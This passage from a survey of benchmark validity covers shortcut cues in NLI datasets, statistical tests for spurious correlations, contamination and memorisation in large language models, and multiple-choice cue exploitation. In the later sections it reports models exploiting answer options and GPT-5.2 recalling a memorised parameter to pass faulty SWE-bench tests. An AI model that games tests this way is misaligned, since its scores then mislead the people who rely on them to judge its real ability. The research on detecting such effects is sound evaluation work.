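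Gururangan and colleagues also asked how much the cues had helped full systems, which receive both sentences. They called test items "Easy" if fastText had labelled them correctly without the premise and "Hard" otherwise. The best of three full systems, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on its Hard ones. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues.

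The drop is good evidence that the overall scores overstated the systems' ability, but weaker evidence that the systems relied heavily on shortcuts. The Hard items are by definition the ones fastText got wrong, so a system that used only fastText's cues would score close to zero on them. DIIN scored 72.7%, so most of its correct answers must have come from something else, presumably from comparing the sentences. The Hard items may also be more difficult for unrelated reasons.

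### Word overlap

Some cues lie in how the premise and hypothesis relate. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the same answer for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail that hypothesis.

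They built a test set called HANS for this rule and two narrower versions of it. For each version they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The vocabulary was chosen so that every noun could plausibly do every action, which stops a system from guessing by plausibility. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, got these results:

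| Rule: the premise entails... | Example on which the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule is right (%) | Accuracy where the rule is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95 | 16 |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99 | 4 |
| any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98 | 16 |

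The same BERT model scored 84% on MNLI. Three older networks showed the same pattern on HANS, and mostly did even worse on examples where the rule gave the wrong answer.

BERT got nearly all of the entailments in HANS right and nearly all of the non-entailments wrong, a pattern that the overlap rule predicts but that difficulty alone would not. The sentences might also be difficult, since crowd workers averaged only 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%).

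McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. They found 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A network can handle these with an extra cue for negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else. BERT probably encoded the grammatical information it needed, because it could match verbs with their subjects in other tests. Yet it never labelled a pair correctly when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

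When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on all parts of HANS. To check whether it had just memorised the templates, they retrained it with some types of sentence left out. BERT did well on several of the missing types, but scored 0% on passive sentences where the entailment holds. The training data still included many passive sentences where the entailment doesn't hold, so BERT may have replaced the overlap rule with the equally bad rule that passives entail nothing.

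### Mirroring the cues

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found a dataset on which they could cancel out the main cues. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions connecting the reason to a claim. The system has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

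BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao, because the task seems to need knowledge about the world that the items don't supply. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run still reached 71%. Both BERT scores are the highest of 20 runs, so they overstate its typical performance, but the medians show a similar pattern (71.2% with the full item and 67.5% with the warrants alone).

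The strongest cue Niven and Kao found was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. On the test set, it was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues too. They also found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

They then made a second version of each item by negating the claim. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant is the right one. In the combined set, every warrant is right once and wrong once, so a system that ignores the claim gets exactly one item of each pair right. BERT's median score fell to 50%, and its best run scored 53%.

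Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of these networks, which had only 1,210 training items, most of them solvable by a shortcut. But BERT might still have learned to follow arguments from better data.

These experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and tested networks trained or fine-tuned on the benchmark's own data. The cues also affect the scores of models that only receive a prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new items that no model could have seen and tested eight large language models on them. Removing nouns hurt every model's performance less on items in MNLI's style than on items without MNLI's best-known cues.

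### A statistical test for cues

Gururangan and colleagues looked for words strongly linked to one label, but there was no agreed way to decide which links are a problem. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed that every simple correlation between a word and a label in a language understanding task is spurious. Context can reverse what any word contributes, as in "hardly amazing", so a competent reader wouldn't base an answer on one word.

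They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. If $x_i$ is a feature, such as the presence of a particular word, and $y$ is the label, then $p(y \mid x_i)$ has to be the same for every label, which means 0.5 when there are two labels. All the information about the answer then lies in how the words combine.

Human writers produce data that deviate from this. Gardner and colleagues model a writer's bias as a tendency to reject certain examples. Suppose that the writer thinks of positive and negative sentences with the word "amazing" equally often, but discards each negative one with probability $r$ and tries again. For every 50 positive sentences that the writer keeps, $50(1-r)$ negative ones survive, so the share of positive sentences is

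$$\frac{50}{50 + 50(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This share is 0.5 if the writer has no bias and 1 if the writer discards every negative example. Collecting more sentences from the same writers makes the deviation from 0.5 easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

To test a word for such a deviation, they use a standard statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias (1/2 for two labels, 1/3 for SNLI). Suppose that a word occurs in 1,000 items of a two-label dataset and 60% of them have the same label. Then

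$$z = \frac{0.6 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1{,}000}} \approx \frac{0.1}{0.0158} \approx 6.3.$$

Chance alone would almost never produce a value this high. The value remains significant after correcting for the number of words tested, which is necessary because some of the thousands of words will look suspicious by chance. For the 28,000 words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which requires a $z$ of about 5. In their model, a share of 60% corresponds to a writer who discards one in three of the examples with the less common label.

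The value of $z$ depends heavily on $n$. If the word occurred in only 100 items, the same 60% would give a $z$ of 2, well below the threshold. With 100,000 occurrences, 50.8% would pass it. So $z$ measures how sure we can be that a correlation exists, and a cue with a high $z$ may still be of little use to a system. A word that is right 60% of the time and occurs in 1,000 of half a million items can hardly affect the overall score.

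Many such words together might still matter. In SNLI, the test flags even ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which are slightly too common in neutral pairs. Gardner and colleagues checked whether a network fine-tuned on SNLI had learned these weaker cues by giving it one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The high-$z$ words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the network may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

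### Is every correlation spurious?

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) challenges the premise of this test. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

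Eisenstein distinguishes two properties of a word. A word is *informative* if knowing that it is present changes the probability of the label. The $z$ test detects informative words. The label is *counterfactually invariant* to a word if changing only that word never changes the label. The typical artifact is informative even though the label is invariant to it.

He shows with a toy language that neither property determines the other. Each sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. A number $\alpha$ sets how much the reviewers prefer pizza to sushi, and the share of pizza sentences that are positive is $(1+\alpha)/2$. If $\alpha = 0.2$, that share is 60%, so 1,000 sentences about pizza would give the $z$ of 6.3 from above. "Delicious" would get the same $z$ if it appeared in as many sentences and 40% of them negated it ("isn't delicious"), leaving 60% positive. Yet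 changing the food never affects the sentiment, while changing "delicious" to "disappointing" always does.

Conversely, a dataset can pass the $z$ test for words that affect the label. If reviewers negate exactly half of their positive sentences and half of their negative ones, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, even though changing either one flips it. Real language is almost never this balanced, so Eisenstein expects nearly every word to be somewhat informative. He concludes that people need knowledge of the language and the task to tell which correlations are dangerous.

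Gardner and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. They also tested which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, and noted that some strong correlations in that task were not artifacts. For example, a phrase with "of" after "have" almost always belongs to the noun, because modern English hardly allows anything else.

Negation in NLI can be a shortcut, but it also seems to carry information that a system needs. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. "Not" seems to be of the second kind, since removing it from a hypothesis often changes the right answer. A system therefore has to use the word, and goes wrong only by using it without the premise. The correlation between negation and contradiction,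 however, is a product of how the data was collected. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), it appears in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words isn't enough. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a system can memorise the four word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

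Balancing word pairs as well would fix this, but the same problem returns with groups of three words, then four. Once we balance every combination up to the length of the longest text, each whole text occurs equally often with every label, and there is nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough useful information.

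They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. Texts leave most of their context unstated, so readers rely on defaults. For example, readers assume that someone who receives a gift is happy about it unless the text suggests otherwise. A system couldn't learn this default from a fully balanced dataset. A test without such defaults would leave out part of language understanding, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

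This disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation between "amazing" and praise is useful for classifying reviews, and object to it only when the aim is to test linguistic competence. Their condition is a reasonable warning about test items, because a system that can answer from one word hasn't shown that it can combine several. It is much less convincing as a definition of what a system shouldn't learn, and Eisenstein's examples show that even a test set can violate it without harm.

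### What partial-input tests cannot show

The hypothesis-only classifier is the best-known *partial-input test*, a test that hides part of each item to see whether a system can still find the answer. Researchers have used the same method on reading comprehension by hiding the passage or the question. A score well above chance shows that the visible part contains some cue. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that the score doesn't identify the cue. It also doesn't distinguish an artifact from legitimate background knowledge.

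A score at chance doesn't prove that a dataset is clean either. Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting a cue in SNLI that requires both sentences. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that the combination identified the label but neither word did so alone. The following scheme, with invented code words, works in this way:

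| | Hypothesis has "red" | Hypothesis has "blue" | Hypothesis has "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has "one" | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has "two" | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Premise has "three" | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so a classifier that is given only one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word. A system that is given both sentences can memorise the nine combinations and get every item right without understanding English. Word overlap in MNLI is a naturally occurring cue of this type. A hypothesis-only classifier could not detect it, because measuring overlap requires both sentences.

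A cue's presence in a dataset does not show that systems use it. A hypothesis-only classifier has to rely on cues because it receives only the hypothesis, while a system that receives both sentences may learn to compare them. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on items that a partial-input classifier had labelled correctly. They edited the context so that the right label changed but the cue remained. A fine-tuned network that relied on the cue would have kept its old answer, but the networks successfully used the new context, even where the cue strongly suggested the old label.

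This finding is compatible with the results on HANS, since a network can use the premise but only to look for shared words. The finding may not hold for other models or datasets, because Srikanth and Rudinger tested only RoBERTa-base on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, as well as models that learn from examples in a prompt, and found that reliance on partial-input cues varied with the task and the data.

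To find out whether a system uses a particular cue, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the answers change. Niven and Kao, and separately McCoy and colleagues, did this with new items on which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled test for models that judge where an automated agent went wrong. The test moves one cue within the record of the agent's actions and leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's verdict must come from the cue.

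Each of these tests requires someone to think of the cue first. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) hope that researchers will eventually find shortcuts by examining a network's internals, without having to guess what to look for. They admit that current methods often can't do this reliably, because several features can appear to explain the same behaviour, and an explanation that holds on one kind of text may fail on another.

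## Shortcuts, memorisation and prior knowledge in large language models

Suppose a reading test gives a model a medical abstract and the question "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" The designers want the model to find the answer in the abstract. But the model could answer "yes" because most questions in the test have that answer (a shortcut), because this question and its answer were in its pre-training data (memorisation), or because it had already learned that smoking causes lung cancer (prior knowledge).

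All of these raise the score, but they make different predictions about other items:

| Explanation | Where the model should do well | Where it should do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Items that contain the cue, including new ones | Items without the cue |
| Memorisation | Items in its training data | New items, even in the same style |
| Prior knowledge | Questions about familiar facts, even new questions with no evidence attached | Questions that only the evidence can answer, such as ones about an invented patient |

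Memorisation requires contamination, but a model may train on a text without becoming able to reproduce it.

### Inference without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used these predictions to investigate an odd result about MNLI. Talman and others had found in 2021 and 2022 that fine-tuned encoders keep much of their accuracy when every noun is removed from the test items, even though people find many of these items difficult or impossible to label. For example, the premise about the baker becomes "The closed her at because the had broken", and the hypothesis that she kept her shop open all day becomes "The kept her open all".

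The new experiments covered fine-tuned encoders and the eight large language models whose MNLI scores appear in the first section. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all words of one class, kept only certain classes, shuffled the words, or hid the premise. To compare systems with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each system retained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

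where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is the score on damaged ones and $c$ is the score from guessing. An $R$ of 100 means no loss, and 0 means a fall to chance. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns, and guessing scores 33.3%, so

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} = 100 \cdot \frac{39.5}{54.5} \approx 72.$$

Large language models need a further correction because damaged sentences bias them towards one label. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated each label's average score across all items, subtracted it from that label's score on each item, and then chose the label with the highest result. This removes a constant preference for one label without using the correct answers, and it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's $R$ on MNLI from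 22 to 49. The correction couldn't be used on Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which don't return label scores.

They compared MNLI with ANLI, an NLI dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues:

| System | Intact ANLI accuracy (%) | MNLI performance kept without nouns ($R$) | ANLI performance kept without nouns ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (a larger version for ANLI) | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
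| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasons before answering | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the two OLMo models, trained on the same data, kept nearly the same share. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a RoBERTa network on MNLI with the nouns removed, and it still scored 85.8% on intact pairs, two points less than one trained normally. A network can apparently learn most of what it needs for MNLI without learning what any noun means.

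This contrast doesn't show that cues are the cause. Some of the remaining performance could come from legitimate inference, since "closed" and "open" still conflict in the damaged example. ANLI items also seem to depend more on details. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed only the numerals, the four open models kept 96–98% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but 65–71% on ANLI. Nouns may also matter more in ANLI.

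Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering, and it kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This may mean that reasoning models rely less on MNLI's cues, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model, 400 items per task and uncorrected answers. Since the correction more than doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure for MNLI, Grok's figure of 43 may be too low. Mistral Large 3, the other model without the correction, also had a fairly small gap between the two tasks.

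### Searching for memorised items

MNLI has been on the internet for years, so memorisation could also explain why models can label its damaged items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first hid one word of each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it, which should be easier if the model has memorised the item. On tasks with two sentences, it recovered 43–70% of the words, but it could often copy the hidden word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35% and was about the same for ANLI as for MNLI.

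They also used Min-K%++, a measure based on the probabilities a model gives to the least likely words in a text. If a model was trained on a text, it should give even the unusual words in it a higher probability than it otherwise would. OLMo 3 32B had its highest scores on the first two of ANLI's three rounds. These rounds use passages from Wikipedia, so the model may have been trained on the passages but not on the test items.

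OLMo's developers publish its training data, so it can be searched directly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of the data for 13-word sequences from benchmark items. They found the premises of 72% and 71% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. Workers had written the hypotheses for the benchmarks, and those of at least 13 words appeared in the data at most 4% of the time.

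If exposure to the text protected a model against missing nouns, ANLI should have been the more robust benchmark. Items with a premise in the training data should also have lost less than other items from the same benchmark. Only seven of 80 such comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and those differences went in both directions. We would expect about four from chance alone.

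This is good evidence that familiarity with the premises doesn't help. It is weaker evidence about memorised items, because a premise on its own doesn't reveal the label. Too few hypotheses appeared in the data for a useful comparison, and the search would have missed reworded copies.

### Cues in new items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the shortcut explanation by using a hypothesis-only classifier to sort MNLI's items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If models use the same cues as the classifier, their scores should fall less on easy items when the text is damaged but those cues remain. OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not" and "never", MNLI's best-known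 cues.

OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, but most of the other models did not. With the nouns removed, GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones. The results on MNLI itself therefore support the shortcut explanation for only three of the eight models.

The 368 new items mentioned in the previous section provide better evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took most of the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two models that were not part of the experiment, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote some hypotheses following MNLI's instructions and others following instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers then labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and only items where the volunteers' labels matched the intended ones were kept. This left 168 items in MNLI's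 style, 148 written to avoid the cues and 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

The hypothesis-only classifier labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly but only 41.9% of the cue-free ones, so the instructions had removed most of what it could use. The models' results were:

| Measure | MNLI-style items | Cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact items (%) | 98–100 | 93–98 |
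| Performance kept without nouns ($R$) | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Performance kept with only nouns and verbs ($R$) | 42–59 | 62–74 |

When the nouns were removed, every model kept more of its score on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models that took this test kept more of their score on the cue-free items. Memorisation can't explain either result, because the items were new, but reliance on shortcuts predicts both. Among the MNLI-style items, removing the nouns also lowered scores on easy items by 11–28 points less than on hard ones. This difference was statistically significant for seven of the eight models, including Grok 4.7.

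But the cues seem to explain only part of MNLI's robustness. Removing them lowered the share of performance that models kept without nouns by 4 to 25 points, depending on the model. Every model still kept a larger share on the cue-free items than on ANLI. The remaining difference could come from cues that nobody thought to remove, from easier inferences in MNLI, or from ANLI's greater dependence on details.

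### Answers the model already knows

A model can also do well on damaged items without relying on cues or memorisation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis showed this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that pairs each question with evidence passages. They damaged or removed the passages but left the questions intact. A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5% on recent test questions, no better than always giving the more common answer (64.9%), so the questions contained no obvious cue.

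As the evidence got worse, most models increasingly answered "yes" by default. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore used AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC with no evidence at all, and 26–51% on MNLI with the premise hidden.

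Memorisation of BioASQ seems unlikely to explain how models answer its questions without evidence. On a related set of questions that ask for a specific fact, models kept a similar share of their performance when the evidence was removed, whether the questions were older or newer than their training data. Most likely, the models already knew the biomedical facts. A high BioASQ score may therefore be a fair measure of biomedical knowledge, but it is poor evidence that a model can read a paper and report its findings.

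Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". A system will score highly on MNLI if it either understands both sentences in each item or exploits enough cues. The presence of cues also doesn't show that the models can't understand the sentences. The models labelled 93–98% of the cue-free items correctly, so they could draw these inferences without the best-known cues.

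That figure is better evidence of understanding than any of the MNLI scores in the first section, though only for simple inferences. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis discarded items on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label, which probably removed many of the difficult ones. Language models wrote the hypotheses and may have left cues of their own in them.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

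Many benchmarks for large language models use multiple-choice questions. Showing a model the options without the question is equivalent to a hypothesis-only test. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way on ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, many at college level) and HellaSwag (common sense). The models received 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt and no other training for the task. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, with a score of 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed many of the answers.

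To check for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues showed the models the question with the right answer copied into all four options, with blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the item could then know which letter was correct. The models almost never beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter, so verbatim memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But this test would miss a model that had learned the items with the options in a different order.

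They then asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. If a model called three options true and one of those was right, it received a third of a point, as if it had guessed among them. Models did better on ARC and MMLU when they could see all the options together, so they must have used relations between the options. For example, three odd numbers and one even number might suggest that the even one is special.

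Models may also infer the original question from the answer options. Balepur and colleagues had Llama 2 write a question to fit the options and then answer it. They examined 43 ARC items for which the model chose the right option and the options could answer the invented question. In 42% of these items, the invented question had the same meaning as the original, though never the same wording. When the model chose a wrong option, the invented question never matched the original.

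Other cues require no reasoning about the question. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) wrote a program that chooses an answer without using the question. It retrieves the Wikipedia passages most similar to the options, then picks the option with the most matching passages. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, it will probably choose Paris. On exams in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science, it scored up to 9.0% above random guessing.

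### Reasoning models and the defence of inference

The models in the 2024 experiments answered without step-by-step reasoning. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, both with and without such reasoning. All scored well above chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved these scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the models could see the question.

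On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it, so their full scores can't come only from the options. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well with the question hidden as with it visible when they answered without reasoning. Those scores are therefore a poor measure of graduate knowledge. The gap between the hidden and visible conditions widened when these models reasoned first.

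Balepur and colleagues argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw. They analysed 180 written chains of reasoning on ARC and found several strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | One option is a universal truth about living things |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders don't eat grass |
| Comparing the options | Three of them are non-renewable resources |
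| Reconstructing the question | The question must be about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Only the last strategy does not use the skills that a science test is meant to measure, and it was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and answered correctly, its reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, its reconstruction matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

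The written reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. Balepur and colleagues checked that the reasoning was consistent with the chosen option and mentioned cues they had planted, but they treat it only as soft evidence. They also say they can't rule out contamination. A model that had seen an item in training might recall its question and present it as an inference, so a good reconstruction doesn't fully distinguish inference from memory.

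Even if most of this success is inference, it is better evidence of the models' ability than of the benchmark's validity. Guessing a hidden question from four options may take considerable skill, but ARC is supposed to measure knowledge of science. If one model outscores another because it is better at analysing options, the difference is what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. Success through elimination is easier to defend as a sign of scientific knowledge, because a model needs some biology to know that spiders don't eat grass. But rejecting three bad answers takes less biology than producing a good one, and people who ask a model a question rarely give it a set of options that includes the answer.

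Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from seeing the options along with the question. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and compared each model's multiple-choice accuracy $A_{MC}$ with its accuracy $A_{FT}$ when it had to produce an answer without options. With $k$ options, their measure of "exploitation" is

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

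For example, a model that can answer 60% of questions without options and guesses the rest from four options should score $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 70\%$. If it scores 90%, then $E = (0.9 - 0.25) - 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.20$, so its success at answering without options and its guessing leave 20 percentage points unexplained.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning. Part of this gap may come from the marking, since a program had to recognise correct answers in free text. For almost every model, guessing didn't explain the gap. When a reasoning model succeeded only with the options, it had picked the option closest to its earlier wrong answer in only about 23% of cases.

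Raman and colleagues also replaced one option with "none of the above", which was the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions. When the question was hidden, this cut the reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Harder wrong answers were less effective, since reasoning models exploited the ten-option MMLU-Pro more easily than other models exploited the original MMLU. Multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for performance without options if models finished reasoning before they saw the options. The format therefore still seems usable, but the defence that models are making clever inferences doesn't justify the usual practice of showing them the options before they reason.

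Multiple-choice scores can also be unreliable or too low. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found that rotating the order of the options changed GPT-4.1 mini's answer on about 20% of MMLU questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B that scored 21 points higher than the model itself on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. They take this as a sign that the model encodes answers it fails to give. But Raman and colleagues cite an analysis in which a small decision tree scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without access to the questions, so the classifier may have learned cues in the dataset instead.

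### Memorised mathematics problems

The most direct way to detect memorisation is to write a new version of a benchmark and compare models' scores on the old and new versions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems from the first section. The new version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models.

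Models could score lower on new problems because those problems are harder, so Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets for the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

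Some newer models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and scores dropped consistently across the Phi and Mistral families. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's test items word for word tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was about 0.6 ($r^2 = 0.36$), which suggests that memorisation caused some of the drops but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

The best models of 2024 showed little or no drop on GSM1k, and even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of memorisation. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developers cleaned the training data for just one model, and think it more likely that Mistral Large could solve the problems whether or not it had seen them. On this view, contamination inflates a score most when a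 model has seen the items but can't yet solve them reliably.

### A contaminated coding benchmark

These results are about models from 2024 and fairly easy problems. A recent case shows that contamination can still distort the scores of the best models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from public code repositories. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests, for instance, required a function name that the description never mentioned.

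OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the items, but not how much that raised their scores, because a model that can recite a solution might also have been able to write it without having seen it.

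The faulty tests make such gains more likely. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the developers had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A skilled programmer who relied on the description alone could have fixed the problem but failed the tests by leaving out the parameter. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

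## Distribution shift

A system that relies on a shortcut will do worse on some new data, but how much worse depends on how those data differ from the benchmark. Let $P(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of inputs and labels, meaning the probability of meeting input $x$ together with label $y$. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the joint distribution of the data that researchers used to train or test a system and that of the data it later meets. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

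$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

The usual types of shift change one factor and leave its partner alone:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | NLI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, $P(x)$ | The right label for each input, $P(y \mid x)$ | Premises come from contracts instead of photo captions |
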